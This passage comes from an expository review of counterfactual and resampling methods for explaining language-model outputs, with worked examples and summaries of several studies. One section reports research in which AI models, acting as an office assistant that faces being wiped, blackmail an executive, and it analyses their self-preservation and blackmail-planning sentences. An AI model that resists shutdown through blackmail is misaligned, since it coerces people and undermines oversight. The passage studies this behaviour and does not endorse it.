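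The figures for the token method are more informative because its design doesn't refer to professions or emotions. Its increase rate was 59%, so in about four cases out of ten, replaying the token noise made the original profession no more likely than a fresh draw would. This supports the worry that token noise loses its connection to meaning soon after the texts diverge. The paper doesn't report the change rate for fresh draws, so it isn't clear whether the token method's change rate of 40% is better than ignoring the original text.

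Another weakness of the change rate is that it counts only the most probable abstraction. In the lion example, each cautious agent has an 83% chance of staying cautious and every brave agent stays brave, so the change rate is zero, even though 10% of all agents would switch from caution to bravery.

A low change rate isn't always desirable either. If the last word of a comment changes from "happy" to "sorry", the continuation should probably express a different emotion. The method allows for this, since an emotion that the new prompt makes nearly impossible can't have a high counterfactual probability, but the measure would still count the change as a failure.

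The same classifier also selects the counterfactuals and scores them, so its mistakes can count as successes. The 2% change rate for emotions looks very low for a classifier with an F1 score of 0.63. That rate measures how often the classifier's own label changed, and human readers might see more changes. The test would be fairer if people or a second classifier labeled the texts.

One printed example shows how a wrong label can affect the comparison. The prompt begins "Also a traditional reporter, this New Jersey", and in the original continuation the subject founds a news website. In the token counterfactual, she earns a law degree, edits a weekly column and contributes to the Huffington Post. The classifier labelled her an attorney, so this counts as a change of profession, although most readers would probably call her a journalist. The abstract counterfactual keeps the profession but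 almost no other detail of the original. Its subject is a Ms. Williams, who reports for a public broadcaster and has worked on "eight continents".

Semantic tightness is a partly independent measure because it uses embeddings instead of the abstraction. Length is unlikely to explain the result, since Liu and Shu found that mpnet's similarities depended little on it. But texts about one profession will resemble each other more than texts about several, so this measure also somewhat favors the abstract method.

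Tightness also doesn't measure correctness, because it compares the counterfactuals only with one another and not with the original. A program that returned the same biography every time would get a perfect score. If the observed text leaves several counterfactuals possible, a good method should return a varied set.

The choice of abstraction affects how large the gap looks. On Reddit comments, switching from emotions to topics raised GPT-2 XL's change rate from 2% to 27% with the abstract method and from 32% to 54% with the token method. An abstraction with a single value would give a change rate of zero for any method. The figures can therefore be compared within a row of the table but not between rows.

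The abstract method doesn't remove the side effects of steering. If the steered model writes about nurses more often, both methods have to reproduce that increase on average. But the abstract method can avoid needless swapping, where some professors become nurses while some nurses become professors. Someone who wants to know whether steering changes the mix of professions should ignore the counterfactuals and count professions in fresh samples from both models.

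### Which question each counterfactual answers

A fresh draw shows what the model might have said to a different prompt. Beckers treats this as the default, but for particular purposes he adds conditions through a "selection function", which lists the responses that may count. To explain a response, for example, he proposes keeping only alternatives that are at least as likely under the new prompt as the original was under the old one. They must also differ enough from the original, relative to the change in the prompt, which is nearly the opposite of keeping the meaning fixed.

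Replaying token noise is useful when an engineer wants to reproduce a fault in a program that used Gumbel noise and stored it. If the agent in the lion example worked this way, it really would have faced the lion in 96% of cases, even though that seems odd given its caution with the bear.

The abstract version shows whether a chosen feature of the response would have survived the change. If the model advised someone to lend the money, that person may want to know whether the accountant prompt would have reversed the advice, regardless of the wording. The first four steps are enough for this, and the fifth adds an example of what the new answer might look like.

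However, no sampler stores noise for meanings such as "cautious" or "lend". The method treats the model as if it first drew a meaning and then found words for it, while the actual program draws one token at a time. The 57% chance that the advice to lend would remain therefore applies to a simplified version of the model. That version can be useful, but an evaluator can't check it by rerunning the program.

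### An agent in a simulated network

For an agent that acts in the world, the outcome also depends on chance events outside the model. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that sets up a mobile phone base station. An operator describes what to test, such as eight users for ten seconds at a given data rate. Llama 3 8B turns the request into a configuration, the network runs it and returns measurements of speed and delay, and the model writes a report. The operator then asks what the report would have said if the request had been different.

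In this study, unlike in the biography experiments, the researchers could compare the counterfactuals with a known answer. The "real" network was a detailed emulator, so they could rerun it with the changed request and the same random seed. GPT-4 wrote 300 pairs of requests that differed in one or more settings, such as the number of users or the rule for sharing capacity.

The study doesn't test abstract counterfactuals, because it models the language model's randomness as Gumbel noise on each token. The researchers already know this noise because they run the sampler themselves, but they have to infer the randomness in the radio network, such as signal fluctuations. They trained a small neural network on runs of a simplified simulator to estimate this randomness from the configuration and the measurements. To produce a counterfactual, the method replays the token noise with the new request,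 runs the new configuration in the simulator with the estimated randomness, and replays the token noise for the report.

The researchers compared this with fresh runs on the detailed emulator and on the simplified simulator. These results cover 100 test cases. The errors are average absolute differences from the true measurements, and the correlations allow for a small shift in time.

| Method | Error in speed | Error in delay | Correlation for speed | Correlation for delay |
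|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, simplified simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fresh run, detailed emulator | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Fresh run, simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The counterfactuals were closer to the truth than a fresh run on the emulator that defined the truth, so information about the original conditions helped more here than a more realistic simulation. GPT-4 also judged the counterfactual report closest to the true one in 92% of cases, the fresh emulator run in 8%, and the fresh simulator run in none. The judge's printed instructions always list the counterfactual report first, which could have biased the judge toward it. But the counterfactuals also did better on the measurements, which don't depend on a judge.

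Reusing the seed doesn't guarantee the same conditions. If the new request adds two users, the emulator may use its random numbers in a different order, much as an extra token shifts the noise in a text. The configuration's strict format probably helps keep the token noise aligned, so a free-form plan would be a harder test.

The quality of the simulator also mattered. Farzaneh and colleagues tried four versions, from one that modelled only the effect of distance on the signal to one with the same dynamics as the emulator. Errors fell with each improvement, and fell most between the crudest versions. Some error remained even with the most realistic simulator because the method still had to estimate the randomness.

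Since that estimate is uncertain, the researchers also developed a method that returns a small set of candidate reports. They keep a candidate if its log-likelihood is high enough and its ROUGE-L overlap with the reports already in the set is low enough. They stop once one candidate is good enough. A set fails if a model judge finds no correct report in it. The researchers tune the cutoffs on 150 cases with known answers and accept only settings that pass a statistical test of the failure rate. For example, if they were testing one setting against a maximum failure rate of 10%, 29 cases without a failure would give a p-value of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047.

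The average failure rate closely followed the chosen tolerance, as intended. But the guarantee applies only to the judge's verdicts on requests like those used for tuning. The user sets the tolerance, which was 50% in two of the paper's additional experiments.

Tuning also requires true counterfactuals, which are available only when someone can rerun the environment with the same randomness. An operator of a physical network would have to tune the method on an emulator and assume that the guarantee also holds on the real network. The ICML conference version of *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* adds a drone navigation task, where the method again did better than standard alternatives.

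## Which part of a long response decided where it ended up?

Most of the interventions so far changed the prompt or the model, but changing the response itself can show which part of a long text led to its conclusion. Most of this work concerns reasoning models, which often write hundreds of sentences of reasoning before they answer.

The usual method is resampling. The evaluator cuts the response at some point, has the model continue from there many times, and labels each continuation by how it ends, such as by its final answer or the advice it gives. Doing this just before a sentence and again just after it shows how much the sentence changed the chance of each ending.

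Resampling draws fresh noise for every continuation, unlike the counterfactuals in the last two sections. It therefore measures only a part's average effect and can't show what that part did in the specific response the user received.

### An example with 200 continuations

Suppose a model is deciding whether to advise someone to lend money to their brother. Halfway through its response it writes "He still hasn't repaid the last loan", and it ends by advising against the loan. An evaluator samples 100 continuations that keep this sentence and 100 that start just before it. In 40 of those that start before it, the model immediately makes the same point.

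| Continuations | Number | Advise against lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Cut before the sentence | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| – model repeats the point | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| – model writes something different | 60 | 18 (30%) |

Comparing the first two rows gives an effect of 30 percentage points. That is too low, because 40 of the continuations "without" the sentence make the same point in other words. Using only the other 60 for comparison gives an effect of 50 points. If the model restates the point with probability q, and the restatement works as well as the original sentence, the first figure is (1 − q) times the second. Here q is 0.4, so 0.6 × 50 = 30.

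The 50 points have a margin of error of about ±14 points. If only eight of the replacements had differed, the margin would be about ±33 points. By the same reasoning as for the accountant prompt, the chance that the original response would have advised lending without the sentence could be anywhere from 63% to 88%.

### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens in GPT-3.5's responses, which are tokens where the mix of possible endings suddenly changes. At each position in a greedy response, they tried every token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations for each. They then weighted the endings by probability and used a statistical test to find the sudden changes.

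In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common ending until the 34th token, where greedy decoding chose "Mia". From then on, the continuations overwhelmingly ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. In some other responses, the likely ending changed at a less obvious token, such as an opening parenthesis in a math solution.

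The test found at least one sudden change in 63% of responses to a letter puzzle, 27% to 43% of responses to four sets of math and knowledge questions, and no responses to a coin-flip puzzle. It also found at least one in 7% of short stories, or about two out of 30. Each story had to finish with one of two given endings, so the analysis would have missed any other change in the plot.

With 30 continuations, a share near 50% is typically off by about 9 points, so a graph of the endings jumps around even where nothing has changed. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) checked how much of this movement is real by using 200 continuations per candidate token or sentence, and 1,000 for two of the questions. Most of the jumps disappeared, leaving long stretches where the mix of endings was flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few true forks.

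The sampling error fell with the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many. To reduce the number needed, the researchers wrote a program that finds the likely forks and pools neighboring positions between forks. When they tested every fourth token, this made 30 continuations about as accurate as 100, but the raw counts were slightly better at the largest forks. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, so it isn't known whether forks are equally rare in open-ended writing.

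### Sentences that anchor the reasoning

A sentence is easier to interpret than a token, and a response has far fewer of them. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 responses from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard math problems. The responses averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence Sᵢ, they sampled 100 continuations with it and 100 without it, and computed

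$$\text{importance}(S_i)=\text{KL}\big(p(A\mid T_i\text{ differs from }S_i)\,\|\,p(A\mid S_i)\big)$$

Here A is the final answer and Tᵢ is the sentence the model wrote in place of Sᵢ. In the example about the brother, the importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or 0.58. If we kept the repeats, it would be only 0.22.

A replacement counts as different if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is below 0.8. That cutoff is the median for such pairs in the study, so about half of all replacements count as different. The encoders also handle negation poorly, so "He has repaid the last loan" might score above 0.8 and be discarded as a repeat, although it would be one of the most informative replacements. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates are noisy when fewer than about ten replacements differ.

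Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work ("Wait, I made a mistake") mattered most. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, ranks calculations highest instead. The two results are compatible because a calculation changes the answer the model can give at that moment, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will probably do the calculation anyway.

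One problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model began by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, and its chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence misses this turning point because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

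### Ideas that come back

Even when the model replaces a sentence with something different, it may return to the same idea later. Suppose the unpaid loan comes up later in 24 of the 60 continuations that differed, and 15 of those 24 advise against lending. Only 3 of the other 36 (8%) do. Counting only those 36, the effect of the idea is 72 percentage points rather than 50.

In *Thought Branches*, the follow-up to *Thought Anchors*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a fictional scenario where an AI model working as an office assistant learns from emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 responses that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Whenever a removed idea reappeared, they cut the text there and resampled. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds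 before it stops reappearing.

When the researchers removed a sentence only once, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. When they counted only continuations in which the idea never came back, sentences that planned the blackmail seemed more important than the others. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003), and one to four rounds of removal eliminated them.

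The result for planning comes partly from the filter itself, which selects continuations by what the model wrote after the cut. A response that never mentions a threat to reveal the affair will rarely end in blackmail, whatever made the model drop the plan. The result for self-preservation is more convincing because the effect was almost zero even with a method that tends to exaggerate effects. However, this result applies only to the written sentences, and Macar and colleagues caution that the model's internal processing could differ.

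Deleting a sentence but keeping the later text understates the sentence's effect even more. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single step, or replacing it with filler, rarely had a meaningful effect, probably because the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps.

The effect of adding a sentence can depend on whether a person or the model wrote it. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern hardly changed the blackmail rate, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point sometimes reduced it to zero. The model ignored 25% of the handwritten sentences and 11% of its own. On math problems, it ignored 9% of the handwritten sentences and 32% of its own, so a model's own wording isn't always more influential.

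### When no single part decides

In some responses, no single sentence decides the conclusion. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favors that answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one they chose a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of that response's reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

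The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices. For example, "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, appeared 30% less often with the hint.

In other cases the prompt largely determines the outcome. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 continuations at each step of math solutions by small Qwen models. With its reasoning mode on, the smallest model was more likely than not to reach the right answer at every step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. On easy problems, many responses had no step that clearly changed how likely the final answer was.

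A limit on the length of continuations can also create false turning points. If each continuation may use only 1,024 tokens, the success rate will jump once the remaining work fits within the limit, even if the response contains no new insight at that point. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compared continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Across 89 math problems and two small models, only 1 of 178 cases counted as a real breakthrough.

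That fraction makes breakthroughs look rarer than they are. The models never reliably solved 84 of the cases and could solve another 43 almost from the first token, which leaves 51 in which a breakthrough could have shown up. The existing text was still useful, since continuing it beat starting again in all nine comparisons with exactly matched lengths. The problem mainly affects comparisons between distant cuts, because the amount of work left is nearly the same just before and just after a single sentence.

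### Predicting the effect without resampling

The main drawback of resampling is the number of tokens it requires. The 2024 study of GPT-3.5 used about a million tokens, or $2, per response. Testing all 144 sentences of an average response in *Thought Anchors* takes 14,400 continuations, or 100 per sentence, because the continuations that follow one sentence can also serve as the comparison for the next. If they average half the response's 4,208 tokens, the total is about 30 million tokens.

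Evaluators who want to measure the effect of a kind of sentence, rather than a particular one, can use less compute by pooling similar sentences. To study how a model screens résumés, Macar and colleagues generated 500 responses for each version of a résumé but only one continuation from each sentence, then grouped the sentences by their embeddings. On one résumé, variants of "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points. On another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

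*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) keeps the response fixed, changes the prompt, and compares the next-token probabilities at each position. This token-level method avoids the noise of sampling continuations, but a large shift in one token's probability may have no effect on how the response ends.

Reading the response takes even less work, but it isn't reliable. Du and colleagues describe two steps in a geometry solution that both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest there is an error. The first left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for the task came close to that limit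 on responses with wrong answers but not on those with right ones.

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasting models to predict the effect of removing part of the prompt, such as one piece of evidence, rather than part of the response. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model ten times with each part and ten times without it. If the original answer appeared in nine runs with the part and three without it, the effect was (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0.67. The forecaster, which starts as a copy of the same model, reads one response and predicts the effect of every part of the prompt.

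The forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured effects, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.67 for GPT-5.4, which read the same responses without special training. For a smaller Qwen model, the figures were 0.65, 0.52 and 0.42. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated compute per prediction, but preparing its training data took a lot of compute, roughly three million runs judging by the number of parts per prompt.

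The forecaster predicted the effects of parts of the prompt almost as well from the prompt and answer alone as it did with the reasoning included, with correlations of 0.714 and 0.723. Its success at this task is therefore weak evidence that the same approach could predict which sentence of the reasoning mattered. The paper's claim that hiding the reasoning substantially hurts predictions does hold for a second task, predicting whether the model would repeat its answer, where the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32.
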